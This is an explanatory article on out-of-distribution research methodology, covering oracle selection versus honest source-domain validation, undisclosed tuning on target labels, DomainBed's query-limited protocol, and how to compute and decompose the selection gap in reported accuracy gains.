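# Tuning on the test domain: oracle selection and undisclosed target tuning in out-of-distribution research

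## Why choosing a model is hard when the test data come from a new domain

Tuning on the test domain means choosing a machine learning model's settings by its accuracy on labeled data from the same domain where researchers then test it. This matters most in out-of-distribution research, which studies how well a model predicts on data unlike its training data. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model trained elsewhere usually has no labeled scans of its own for choosing among versions of the model. If researchers used labeled scans from their test hospital to choose the version they reported, the buyer should expect lower accuracy than the published figure.

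### Domains, candidates and selection rules

A domain (many papers write "environment") is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one drawing style or one position of a phone on the body. Formally, it is a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, study models that use a phone's motion sensors to infer whether its owner is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. They treat a new user, device or sensor position as a new domain because it changes how the data are generated, which converting units generally does not do.

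Source domains are the domains whose labeled data researchers use for training. The target domain, or test domain, is the one on which they score the finished model, and its labels should play no part in building it. Domain generalization is the task of training on several source domains in order to predict well on a target domain from which no data are available. One common benchmark, PACS, holds 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. An experimenter trains on three styles and tests on the fourth. (The neighboring field of domain adaptation is more lenient and allows unlabeled target data during training.)

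The usual baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all n labeled source examples and adjusts the model f to minimize the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The model can use any pattern that lowers this average. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The network can succeed by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Landscape is a spurious feature here because it correlates with the label in the source domains but may not elsewhere. The paper's method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), adds a training penalty meant to make a model rely only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every source domain.

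Whatever the method, training yields many models, because researchers try different hyperparameters and save several checkpoints. Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses and training does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the weight of IRM's penalty. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) saved 51 checkpoints per run, one every 100 steps from step 0 to step 5,000. Trying 20 combinations of hyperparameter values with 51 checkpoints each would produce 1,020 models. These models form the candidate pool, and a selection rule is the procedure that picks one of them.

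### What a validation set guarantees

In ordinary supervised learning, choosing a model is routine. The researcher divides the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints, and a test set for the final score. This works because the validation and test examples come from the same distribution, so a model's validation accuracy differs from its test accuracy only by sampling noise.

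Liu and colleagues put a bound on that noise with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Take T candidates and N validation examples, spread evenly over the source domains. With probability at least 1 − α, the validation accuracy of every candidate lies within

r = 100 × √( ln(2T/α) / 2N )

percentage points of its true accuracy on the source domains. For 51 checkpoints, 10,000 validation examples and α = 0.05, r comes to about 2 points. The candidate with the best validation score is then at most about 4 points worse than the truly best one, and usually much closer, since the bound covers the worst case. Four times as many examples halve r. The one important condition is that the validation examples had no influence on how the candidates came about.

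*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that the assumption that training and test data share a distribution often fails in practice. Validating a model on an unseen domain would require labeled examples from that domain, which the task by definition does not provide. The validation data must therefore come from the source domains, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that validation and test performance are then not guaranteed to agree.

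Liu and colleagues prove that no rule using only source data can guarantee choosing the best checkpoint for every target domain. Suppose two checkpoints, a and b, disagree on an input x. One target domain contains only x, with a's answer as the correct label, and another contains only x, with b's answer as the correct label. The best checkpoint for one domain is wrong for the other. Because the source data are identical in both cases, the rule makes the same choice in both, or chooses a with the same probability if it chooses at random, so it cannot be certain of being right both times.

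The proof allows any target domain, including absurd ones. Source data can be a good guide when the target resembles the sources in some known respect, but using them this way means assuming that the resemblance holds. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already drawn the practical conclusion that choosing a model requires assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data, and that a domain generalization method without a selection rule is incomplete.

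### Three selection rules and their assumptions

Their paper introduced DomainBed, a public testbed that compares domain generalization methods under fixed selection rules. It names three.

Source-domain validation (DomainBed's term is "training-domain validation") splits each source domain into a training part and a validation part, then picks the model with the highest accuracy on the combined validation parts. This method assumes that source and target examples follow similar distributions.

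Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a model several times with the same hyperparameters, holding out a different source domain each time and scoring the model on it. The researcher picks the hyperparameters with the best average score and retrains on all the source domains. This assumes that the source and target domains are drawn from one larger population of domains, so that generalizing to a held-out source resembles generalizing to the target.

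Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on labeled data from the target domain. It requires target labels, which are unavailable by the definition of the task, but no theory of how the domains are related. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) calls it unrealistic to assume that the test environment is available for tuning or for deciding when to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark methods, but they report its results, with restricted access to the target data, to indicate how much accuracy might improve with better selection rules.

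Selecting a model by either source-based rule is honest because it uses no target labels. Leave-one-domain-out looks closer to the real problem, since it scores models on a domain they have not seen, but there is little evidence that it chooses better models. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) combined the two rules, using source-domain validation to shortlist 16 of 64 hyperparameter settings and then reranking them by leave-one-domain-out accuracy, with a deduction for uneven results across domains. Zaveri fixed the combined rule in advance and tested it on 14 target domains from two image datasets that had not been used to design it. Compared with plain source-domain validation, average accuracy (with every class weighted equally) rose by 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960, and accuracy fell on nine of the 14 domains. Zaveri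 considers two explanations plausible. The differences among the source domains may not resemble the difference that matters at the target, and each trial model learns from one domain fewer than the final model will. This was a test of one rule with one pretrained network, so it does not rule out the whole approach, but it does show that a selection method's resemblance to deployment is not enough evidence that it chooses better models.

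### When the two columns disagree

Suppose a researcher has trained a new method on photographs, paintings and cartoons, with sketches as the target domain, and has four candidate models.

| Model | Source-validation accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0 | 71.0 |
| B | 93.6 | 74.5 |
| C | 92.8 | 79.0 |
| D | 81.0 | 62.0 |

Source-domain validation picks model A, which scores 71.0% on sketches, while oracle selection picks model C, which scores 79.0%. This 8-point difference is the selection gap, defined as target accuracy under oracle selection minus target accuracy under honest selection, for the same method and candidate pool. A user without labeled sketches would have chosen model A.

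In this example, source validation correctly rules out model D but ranks the top three in reverse order. Real candidate pools show a similar pattern. Zaveri found that, across all 64 hyperparameter settings, source validation ordered the models much as target accuracy did. The mean rank correlation was 0.81 on one image benchmark (VLCS) and 0.94 on another (Office-Home), where 1 would mean identical order. Liu and colleagues looked only at checkpoints within half a point of the best source accuracy in their run. Among these, the mean rank correlation between source and target accuracy was −0.05 on Office-Home, 0.14 on PACS and 0.07 on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. Correlations always shrink over such a narrow range, and checkpoints are not hyperparameter settings, but researchers choose their final model from this narrow range at the top.

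Spurious features can make the weak signal misleading. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports checkpoints with high validation accuracy that do poorly on the test domain, and attributes this to the spurious correlation, which is also present in the validation set. In the cow example, a model that classifies by landscape scores well when the validation photographs also show cows in pasture.

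Choosing a checkpoint by source validation can lose much of the possible improvement on the target. For their most elaborate combinations of techniques, Napoli and Borin compared the checkpoint chosen this way with the best checkpoint for the target in the same training run. The chosen checkpoint achieved about 53% of the available improvement over plain ERM when the target was a different dataset, and about 26% when it was a different phone position on the body.

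### Two meanings of "oracle"

The word "oracle" has a second use in this literature that is easy to confuse with the first. Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a two-class digit task in which color predicts the label in training but that correlation is reversed at test time. For comparison, they trained a model with ERM on grayscale copies of the images and labeled it "oracle". That model cannot use color, and it reached 73.0% accuracy on the target domain.

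Researchers can build the grayscale model without target labels if they already know which feature is spurious, whereas oracle selection requires target labels but no knowledge of the features. The grayscale model indicates how well a model can do on digit shape alone. Oracle selection shows the best result that any selection rule could have achieved with a particular candidate pool, which may contain no model that ignores color. So readers can't tell from a row marked "oracle" in a table of Colored MNIST results how the researchers chose the hyperparameters for the other rows.

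### Open oracle selection and undisclosed target tuning

Researchers who select a model on the target domain all rank the candidates by target accuracy and take the top one. Whether this is acceptable or misleading depends on what they report and what they compare the selected model's accuracy with.

Some papers disclose that they used test-domain data to select models, so readers can allow for this when judging the results. *PEER pressure* (2025), a paper on generalization from a single source domain, states that it tuned its hyperparameters on the "oracle" test dataset, as earlier work did, and adds results from validation sets that contain no target data. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for activity recognition from sensors, relies mainly on source-domain validation and gives oracle results as a supplement, with a warning that they may be optimistic.

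Undisclosed target tuning means using target labels to choose settings or checkpoints without reporting it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed that some papers leave out how they chose their hyperparameters, so the test data may have guided the choice. This omission doesn't prove that target tuning occurred, but it leaves readers unable to interpret the result.

Suppose that in the invented example, ERM chosen by source-domain validation scores 73.0% on sketches. A paper that compares this with 79.0% for the new method appears to show a gain of 6 points. But source-domain validation would choose model A for the new method, which scores 71.0%, 2 points worse than ERM. The 79.0% would be a legitimate upper bound if the paper labeled it as oracle selection and compared it with an oracle-selected ERM. Even then, it would be poor evidence that one method beats another. *Understanding Hessian Alignment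 for Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that under oracle selection, a method with more hyperparameters and training tricks has more freedom to fit the test data and can score higher for that reason alone.

Target tuning can also happen before the official selection begins, without any intent to deceive. Yu and colleagues warn that researchers may use target results to narrow the range of hyperparameters and then run a standard source-validation protocol within that range. If earlier experiments on sketches had led the researcher to drop the settings behind models A and B, only C and D would remain. Source-domain validation would then pick model C, and the researcher could report 79.0% and truthfully name source-domain validation as the selection method.

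## How to run oracle selection as an upper bound

Oracle selection gives a meaningful upper bound only if the researcher limits in advance how the selection may use target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that without a limit, one could train on the labeled target data. They recommend identifying oracle results as such and stating the policy for limiting access. DomainBed allows each method 20 queries per target domain, each measuring one model's accuracy on labeled target data.

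### The DomainBed procedure

In a benchmark with domains A, B, C and D, where D is the target, the researcher shuffles each domain and splits it into a large part with 80% of the examples and a small part with 20%. The researcher then trains models on the large parts of A, B and C. For oracle selection, the researcher chooses the model with the highest accuracy on the small part of D and scores it on the large part of D. For source-domain validation, the researcher chooses by accuracy on the small parts of A, B and C instead, but still scores the chosen model on the large part of D.

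Choosing and scoring a model on different target examples keeps lucky selection from inflating the score. An average PACS domain has about 2,500 images, so its small part has about 500. On 500 images, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The model that scores highest out of 20 was probably lucky as well as good, and that luck does not carry over to images not used to choose it.

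For each method and target domain, the researcher draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters from fixed ranges. These include settings that all methods share, such as the learning rate, so no method has to run with values that suited another. The cap of 20 prevents a method from winning just because it had more attempts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried limiting the number of target examples instead of the number of queries, but the results varied too much. With 50 images instead of 500, the standard error in the example above would be 5.7 points.

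All 20 models train for the same number of steps, and oracle selection uses only the last checkpoint of each. If it used every recorded checkpoint, a sample configuration in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which trains for 2,500 steps and records accuracy every 300, would raise the number of queries from 20 to at least 160. Using only the last checkpoint also prevents researchers from stopping a run early because target accuracy has peaked.

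Finally, the researcher repeats the whole study three times with new hyperparameter draws, new initial weights and new data splits, then reports the mean and its standard error. In a single study, one method might beat another only because its 20 draws happened to include a good setting. Repeating just the final training run with new seeds would not reveal this. Repeating the whole study takes a lot of compute. With fourteen methods and seven datasets, the published study required training 58,000 models.

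### What the bound covers

Let M be the candidate pool and a(m) the accuracy of model m on the target domain. Whatever rule a researcher uses to pick a model from M, the accuracy of the chosen model cannot exceed

max a(m), taken over all m in M.

Oracle selection estimates this maximum but can fall slightly short, because the best model may not score highest on the small part of the target domain used for selection. A selection rule that uses no target data can therefore occasionally score higher than the oracle by chance.

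The bound applies only to choosing within M, not to the method in general. In the invented sketch example, the oracle picked model C at 79.0%. Even if an untried fifth setting would have reached 83%, the oracle result would still be 79.0%. Better search ranges, longer training or a larger network could take the same method past this bound.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that oracle results can be optimistic, because selection uses the test distribution, or pessimistic, because the query limit reduces the number of hyperparameter combinations considered.

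DomainBed's code can also make the oracle's score too low for an upper bound. In Facebook's *model_selection.py*, the file that implements the selection rules, source-domain validation chooses the best of all saved checkpoints in each run, while the oracle uses only the last. The model that source validation picks may therefore not be available to the oracle. On DomainNet, a large image benchmark, IRM averaged 33.9% under source validation and 28.0% under the oracle, though chance could explain the difference, given standard errors of 2.8 and 5.1 points. A researcher who wants a true upper bound on source validation should give both rules the same checkpoints.

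### Larger pools give higher bounds

Researchers use "oracle" for selection from several kinds of pool. The table gives each pool's size, assuming 20 hyperparameter settings, 51 checkpoints per run (the number Liu and colleagues saved) and DomainBed's fourteen methods.

| The oracle chooses among | Candidates | The result bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoints of one method's 20 runs | 20 | any rule for setting hyperparameters, with training length fixed |
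| All checkpoints of one run | 51 | any rule for deciding when to stop that run |
| All checkpoints of one method's 20 runs | 1,020 | any rule for doing both |
| Last checkpoints of all fourteen methods | 280 | any rule for choosing a method and its hyperparameters |

Adding candidates never lowers the oracle's score, since the old best model is still in the pool. In the sketch example, an oracle that chooses among models A, B and D gets 74.5%. Adding model C raises this to 79.0%. Source validation picks model A, which gets 71.0%, in both cases, so the selection gap grows from 3.5 to 8 points even though a user would get the same model.

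The bound rises faster with the number of candidates when their target accuracies vary more. If these accuracies were independent and normally distributed, the best of 20 would average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 40 would average 2.16, and the best of 1,020 about 3.2. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so they raise the bound less than this calculation suggests. The small increase from 20 to 40 is consistent with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that running more than 20 trials did not significantly improve their results.

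Pooling several methods can raise the oracle score more, because different methods do well on different datasets. In DomainBed's published oracle results, the best single method averages 69.2% over the seven datasets, while choosing the best method for each dataset averages 71.1%. Part of this increase is luck, because the same scores are used to choose the methods and to evaluate them. Still, a comparison between a pooled oracle and a single method's oracle reflects differences in the pools as well as in the models.

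### Valid and invalid comparisons

A researcher may have a promising training method but no good rule yet for setting its penalty weight. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest evaluating such a method with an oracle instead of an improvised rule, because the method may lead to a better one. The baseline then needs an oracle too, with the same number of queries. WOODS, another out-of-distribution benchmark, uses DomainBed's rule of one query per hyperparameter setting. According to its documentation, this breaks the assumption of no access to the test domain, but the results are still informative about how different training objectives perform.

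Oracle selection can also show why a method fails. If even the model chosen by oracle selection is poor, a better selection rule cannot help, and the researcher has to change the training or widen the search. If oracle selection picks a good model but source validation does not, the selection rule is the problem. A better rule that uses no target data may still not exist, because the source data may not contain the information needed to recognize the good model.

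The apparent 6-point gain in the sketch example comes from an invalid comparison between an oracle-selected method and a baseline selected without target data. DomainBed's results show how misleading this kind of comparison can be. When every method used source validation, none exceeded ERM's average accuracy by more than one point, and the same was true when every method used oracle selection. But ERM with oracle selection beat ERM with source validation by 2.1 points. Changing only the selection method therefore produced a larger gain over ERM than any of the thirteen competing methods achieved in a fair comparison.

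### Do methods with more hyperparameters profit more?

Giving every method an oracle may still be unfair. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* argues that methods with more hyperparameters and training tricks, such as warmup phases and moving averages, have extra freedom, and concludes that oracle results should not be used to compare methods at all.

An equal query budget partly addresses this objection. In DomainBed's experiments on photographs and drawings, ERM has four hyperparameters, which are learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. DANN, a method that trains a second network to make features from different domains hard to tell apart, has at least eight more. A grid search with three values per hyperparameter would give ERM 81 candidates and DANN at least 531,441. DomainBed gives each method 20 draws, so DANN's are spread over a much larger space.

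Methods with the same budget can still differ in how much their candidates' target accuracies vary. Assuming a bell curve, the best of 20 candidates beats the average one by 1.9 points if those accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and by 5.6 points if it is 3 points. An additional penalty weight that strongly affects the model's behavior can widen the spread, which increases the gain from oracle selection with the same 20 queries.

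The published results suggest that the number of hyperparameters matters less than this spread. DANN and its variant CDANN are tuned over the same hyperparameters, but moving from source validation to the oracle raised DANN's average by 1.6 points and CDANN's by 2.6, with ERM in between at 2.1. The Hessian paper's own two methods, HGP and Hutchinson, each add the same two penalty weights to ERM. Over four datasets, HGP gained 0.2 points and Hutchinson 1.0, while ERM gained 0.4. This is weak evidence, because the differences are small, the averages are noisy, and the two selection rules choose from different checkpoints. It does not support the simple version of the objection, that more hyperparameters always mean a larger gain.

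The Hutchinson result shows why the paper's caution is reasonable. The method ties with ERM at 67.6% under source validation but leads 68.6% to 68.0% under the oracle. A reader who saw only the oracle results would credit the method with an advantage that it doesn't have under source validation.

Yu and colleagues warn about tuning done before the official search, and a query budget does not cover that either. If target results guided the choice of search ranges or training tricks, all 20 candidates benefit, but the official count is still 20.

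### Adding noise to the answers

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention an alternative to counting queries, which is to add random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it. The idea comes from work on the reusable holdout, a set of test data that researchers can consult many times without fitting their models to its peculiarities. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. The researcher can use the training data freely but can reach the holdout data only through the algorithm, which starts with a threshold T (0.04, for example) and a budget B. For each model that the researcher submits, it works as follows:

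1. If the budget is used up, the algorithm gives no answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set, and compares the difference with T plus random noise.
3. If the difference is below this noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the training accuracy. The researcher learns only that the two accuracies are close.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout accuracy plus fresh noise, reduces the budget by one and redraws part of the threshold's noise.

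The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means no single holdout example can change the answers much. A researcher who sees only these answers cannot learn enough about individual examples to tailor a model to them.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They then selected 500 attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and built a classifier from them. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same holdout set. This overfitting disappeared when they selected the attributes through Thresholdout instead.

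According to *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a summary by one of the co-authors, the permitted number of uses grows roughly with the square of the number of holdout examples. In the full paper, this limit applies to answers that use up the budget (step 4), while the number of answers that merely confirm the training accuracy can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set.

With oracle selection, nearly every Thresholdout query would use up budget. The training data come from the source domains and the holdout data from the target, and accuracy on the two usually differs by far more than the threshold. Model A in the sketch example scores 94.0% on source validation data and 71.0% on the target. Thresholdout would therefore amount to answering a limited number of queries with added noise.

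The paper's theorem also requires more than 90 million target examples to guarantee that 20 such answers are all within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the theorem's values for direct use, and their experiment used much looser ones. But for 20 models fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same assurance with about 1,340 examples and no noise. DomainBed's candidates meet that condition because the researcher draws all 20 settings before seeing any target accuracy.

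The reusable holdout is better suited to cases where researchers see their target results, revise the method and test it again on the same benchmark, often over several years. Hardt mentions a variant called the Ladder, designed for public leaderboards, where this happens constantly. Both algorithms prevent a model from fitting the particular target examples in the holdout set, but their answers still reveal which models do well on the target domain, so selecting a model with either one is still oracle selection.

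## How to compute the part of a gain that comes from selection

A published gain over a baseline can come partly from a better training method and partly from using target labels to choose the model. The two parts can be separated by subtraction if the paper reports the target accuracy of both methods with and without target labels used for selection.

### Two formulas

In this section, M stands for a new method together with its candidate pool, and B for a baseline, such as ERM, with its own pool. A_o(M) is the target accuracy of M under oracle selection, and A_h(M) is its target accuracy under honest selection. The selection gap is

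G(M) = A_o(M) − A_h(M).

Some papers compare a new method under oracle selection with a baseline under honest selection. Substituting A_h(M) + G(M) for A_o(M) gives

A_o(M) − A_h(B) = [A_h(M) − A_h(B)] + G(M).

The term in brackets is the honest gain, the improvement a user without target labels gets by switching from B to M, and the rest of the gain comes from selection.

If both methods have an oracle, the same substitution for B gives

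A_o(M) − A_o(B) = [A_h(M) − A_h(B)] + [G(M) − G(B)].

Selection then adds only the difference between the two gaps, which is zero if both methods profit equally from target labels.

In the invented sketch example, ERM scores 73.0% under source validation. Suppose it scores 77.5% under the oracle. Its gap is then 4.5 points, compared with 8.0 for the new method.

| Comparison | Result | Honest gain | Added by selection | Question it answers |
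|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 71.0 − 73.0 = −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | Which method should a user without target labels choose? |
| Both oracle | 79.0 − 77.5 = +1.5 | −2.0 | +3.5 | Which pool contains the better model for this target? |
| Oracle against honest | 79.0 − 73.0 = +6.0 | −2.0 | +8.0 | What would someone gain by changing the method and obtaining target labels at once? |

All three results describe the same trained models. ERM is the better choice for a user without labeled sketches. But the new method's pool contains a slightly better model for sketches, which could justify research on a selection rule that finds it.

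If a paper reports only 79.0 and 73.0, a reader cannot compute the honest gain, which is 6 points minus the unknown gap G(M). If G(M) exceeds 6 points, the new method is worse than the baseline for anyone without target labels.

### What the gap consists of

Each candidate is one hyperparameter setting trained with one random seed. Its measured target accuracy is the sum of three terms:

measured accuracy = average for the setting + luck of the training run + sampling error.

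The first term is the setting's true target accuracy, averaged over all seeds. The second is the difference between this particular network's true accuracy and that average. The third is the sampling error from measuring accuracy on a limited number of target examples. Oracle selection picks the candidate with the highest total, which tends to be one for which all three terms are favorable. The selection gap therefore includes real information about which settings suit the target, but also lucky training runs and sampling noise.

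Sampling noise contributes to the gain when the same target examples both select and score a model. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured a similar bias without any change of domain. On thirteen datasets, they compared two ways of estimating a classifier's error by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing. In the first, they chose the hyperparameters once, using all the data, including examples later used for testing. In the second, they chose them again for each split, using only the training part. The first way gave a lower error estimate on all thirteen datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, although the classifier had only two hyperparameters. In many cases the bias was as large as the usual difference between competing classifiers.

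Lucky training runs are harder to recognize, because sampling noise can make a run score well on one set of test images without being better in general. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, changing only the random seed. The average run scored 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test images in half. The runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half was sampling noise.

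That result applies when training and test data share a distribution. Under a distribution shift, Jordan found large real differences between runs. Zaveri retrained chosen settings with five seeds each and also found that results on unseen domains varied substantially between seeds. If 20 settings were equally good on average and their runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs would beat the average by about 3.7 points. Oracle selection would include that advantage in the reported result even though the hyperparameters made no difference.

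Researchers can check their own runs as Jordan did, by comparing each run's accuracy on two halves of the target data. The covariance between the two accuracies across seeds estimates how much true accuracy varies from run to run. This variation depends on the dataset. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared seeds by how reliably the networks' answers withstand small changes to the input. The correlation between results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for networks trained on MNIST digits but fell to 31.1% for networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset.

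Luck should count toward the gain only if users download the selected network itself, because training a new network with the recommended hyperparameters does not reproduce that luck.

The rest of the gap comes from information about the settings themselves. Target labels might show, for example, that sketches need a stronger penalty than source validation suggests. This advantage remains after retraining and on new examples from the same target domain, but it may not carry over to another domain. When Yu and colleagues chose one setting for three target domains instead of for one, the gap in one of their tests fell from 1.26 to 0.72 points. Some of that decrease may come from less noise, since averaging over three domains also uses more test images.

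### Which designs remove which part

The table shows what happens to each part of the gap, on average, under different experimental designs.

| Design | Sampling noise | Lucky runs | Information about settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on target examples not used for selection | Removed | Remain | Remains |
| Train every setting with r seeds and select by the mean | Somewhat smaller | Smaller by a factor of √r | Remains |
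| Retrain the chosen settings with new seeds, but score on the same target examples | Partly removed | Removed | Remains |
| Retrain with new seeds and score on new target examples | Removed | Removed | Remains |
| Repeat the whole study and average the results | Remains | Remain | Remains |

Retraining alone leaves some sampling noise because a setting may happen to suit the particular images the researcher used to choose it. New networks trained with that setting would also do well on those images. Repeating the whole study shows how much the gap varies, but selection favors lucky candidates in each repetition, so averaging the results does not remove the bias.

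Suppose the 79.0% for model C in the sketch example comes from the same images the researcher used to select it. On new sketches, model C scores 78.0% and model A, which source validation selected, still scores 71.0%. The gap falls from 8.0 to 7.0 points, so sampling noise accounted for about 1 point. The researcher then retrains networks with each model's settings, using five new seeds, and scores them on new sketches. The average is 76.0% for model C's settings and 71.5% for model A's, a gap of 4.5 points. Lucky runs therefore accounted for about 2.5 points, and information about the settings accounted for the remaining 4.5.

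These estimates have their own errors. The last one may also underestimate the value of perfect information, because the oracle can pick a setting that had a lucky run but is not the best on average.

Published gaps often mix these parts. DomainBed selects and scores on separate target examples, but it scores the selected network itself, so its gaps still include gains from lucky runs. Yu and colleagues measured the gap, which they call "leakage", by taking the highest test accuracy directly, so their figure includes all three parts. For their leaderboards, which use source validation, they reran each chosen setting twice with new seeds. If the reported mean includes the original run, it still contains one third of that run's lucky gain.

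### How large the sampling noise can be

With n target examples and true accuracy p, the measured accuracy of one fixed model has standard deviation

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 2,000 images and a true accuracy of 75%, σ is 0.97 percentage points. A single model's sampling error averages zero, but the largest of several models' errors is usually positive.

Suppose that K candidates all have a true accuracy of 75% and that their errors ε₁, …, ε_K follow a normal distribution. The oracle then picks the model with the largest error, and the expected inflation of its score is the expected maximum. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives the bound

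E[max εᵢ] ≤ σ√(2 ln K).

The proof takes any positive number λ. The exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error, and each term in that sum has expected value exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

E[max εᵢ] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals the bound. No step requires the errors to be independent.

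For K = 20, the bound is 2.45σ. The actual expected maximum for independent errors is about 1.87σ. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use an approximation that is easy to compute for any K:

E[max εᵢ] ≈ σ Φ⁻¹((K − α)/(K − 2α + 1)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Setting α to 0.375 gives 1.87 for 20 candidates, and their more cautious choice of 0.5 gives 1.96. With 2,000 images, the inflation is therefore about 1.8 points, although the 20 models are equally good.

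The next table gives the expected inflation in percentage points for independent errors and a true accuracy of 75%.

| Target images | 2 candidates | 20 candidates | 1,020 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Starting from 20 candidates and 2,000 images, cutting the images to 500 adds more inflation than raising the number of candidates to 1,020.

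Real models share many of their errors, which makes the inflation smaller. If an image is so unclear that every candidate gets it wrong, it lowers all the scores equally and has no effect on which candidate wins. Only images on which some candidates are right and others wrong matter. For 20 equally accurate models, where each pair differs in this way on a share d of the images, the inflation is about

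1.87 × √(d/2n).

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) examined 66 models for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas the figure would have been 62% if their mistakes had been independent. The 85% agreement gives d = 0.15, which lowers the inflation on 2,000 images from 1.8 to 1.1 points. If all the candidates gave identical answers, d and the inflation would both be zero.

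Mania and colleagues also found that models from a hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10 were highly similar, and these models are closer to a typical candidate pool. But they tested the models on data like the training data. Networks may disagree more on an unfamiliar domain, so a researcher should measure d on the target examples.

The calculation also assumes that no candidate is truly better than the others. McLatchie and Vehtari note that the bias is negligible when one model is clearly best, because selection then hardly depends on noise. A model with an inflated score can still be a good choice. In their simulation with many nearly equivalent regression models, the selected model's score was too high, but the model was hardly worse than the best one available.

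### Common errors in reading a gap

A measured gap can be negative by chance when researchers select models on some target examples and score them on others. In DomainBed's first release, for example, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 67.5% for ERM on Office-Home under source validation and 67.1% under the oracle, each with a standard error of 0.5. Researchers should report negative gaps unchanged, since replacing them with zero would make the average gap too large. If researchers use the same examples to select and score, and both rules choose from the same pool, the gap cannot be negative, so a negative value would indicate unequal pools or a mistake in the code.

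Unequal pools also distort the difference G(M) − G(B). Suppose the new method has 100 candidates and the baseline has 20, and target accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points in both pools. The best of 100 independent candidates averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.87 for the best of 20. The new method then gains 1.3 points from its larger pool alone. A researcher can correct for this by repeatedly drawing 20 of the 100 candidates at random, applying oracle selection to each draw, and averaging the results.

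Two selection methods can try the same number of candidate settings but use different amounts of compute. In an experiment by Zaveri with three source domains, scoring each setting by leaving out one domain at a time took three training runs, while ordinary source validation took one.

Even with equal pools, the gap depends on the honest rule. In the sketch example, a rule that picked model D at 62.0% would increase the gap from 8 to 17 points without changing any model. For ERM in DomainBed's first release, the average gap was 1.9 points relative to source validation but 5.1 relative to leave-one-domain-out validation. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports that source validation on colored digits passed over many models with accuracies above 90%, and suggests that a different rule might have chosen better ones. A large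 gap may therefore reflect a poor honest rule more than any special value of target labels. A paper should name the rule whenever it reports a gap.

This dependence can make an oracle comparison unfair to a method that already has a reliable honest rule. Cawley and Talbot studied a common shortcut in which researchers choose hyperparameters on the first five splits of a dataset and use the medians for every split. On the banana dataset, the shortcut lowered the measured error of kernel ridge regression by 0.226 points compared with choosing afresh on each split, but lowered that of a Gaussian process classifier by only 0.043. It significantly favored kernel ridge regression on five of the thirteen datasets. The shortcut helped most when the original selection criterion was noisy, so it hid that weakness. Cawley and Talbot found a bias even on artificial data where the selection and test examples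 never overlapped, because taking the median made the hyperparameters more stable.

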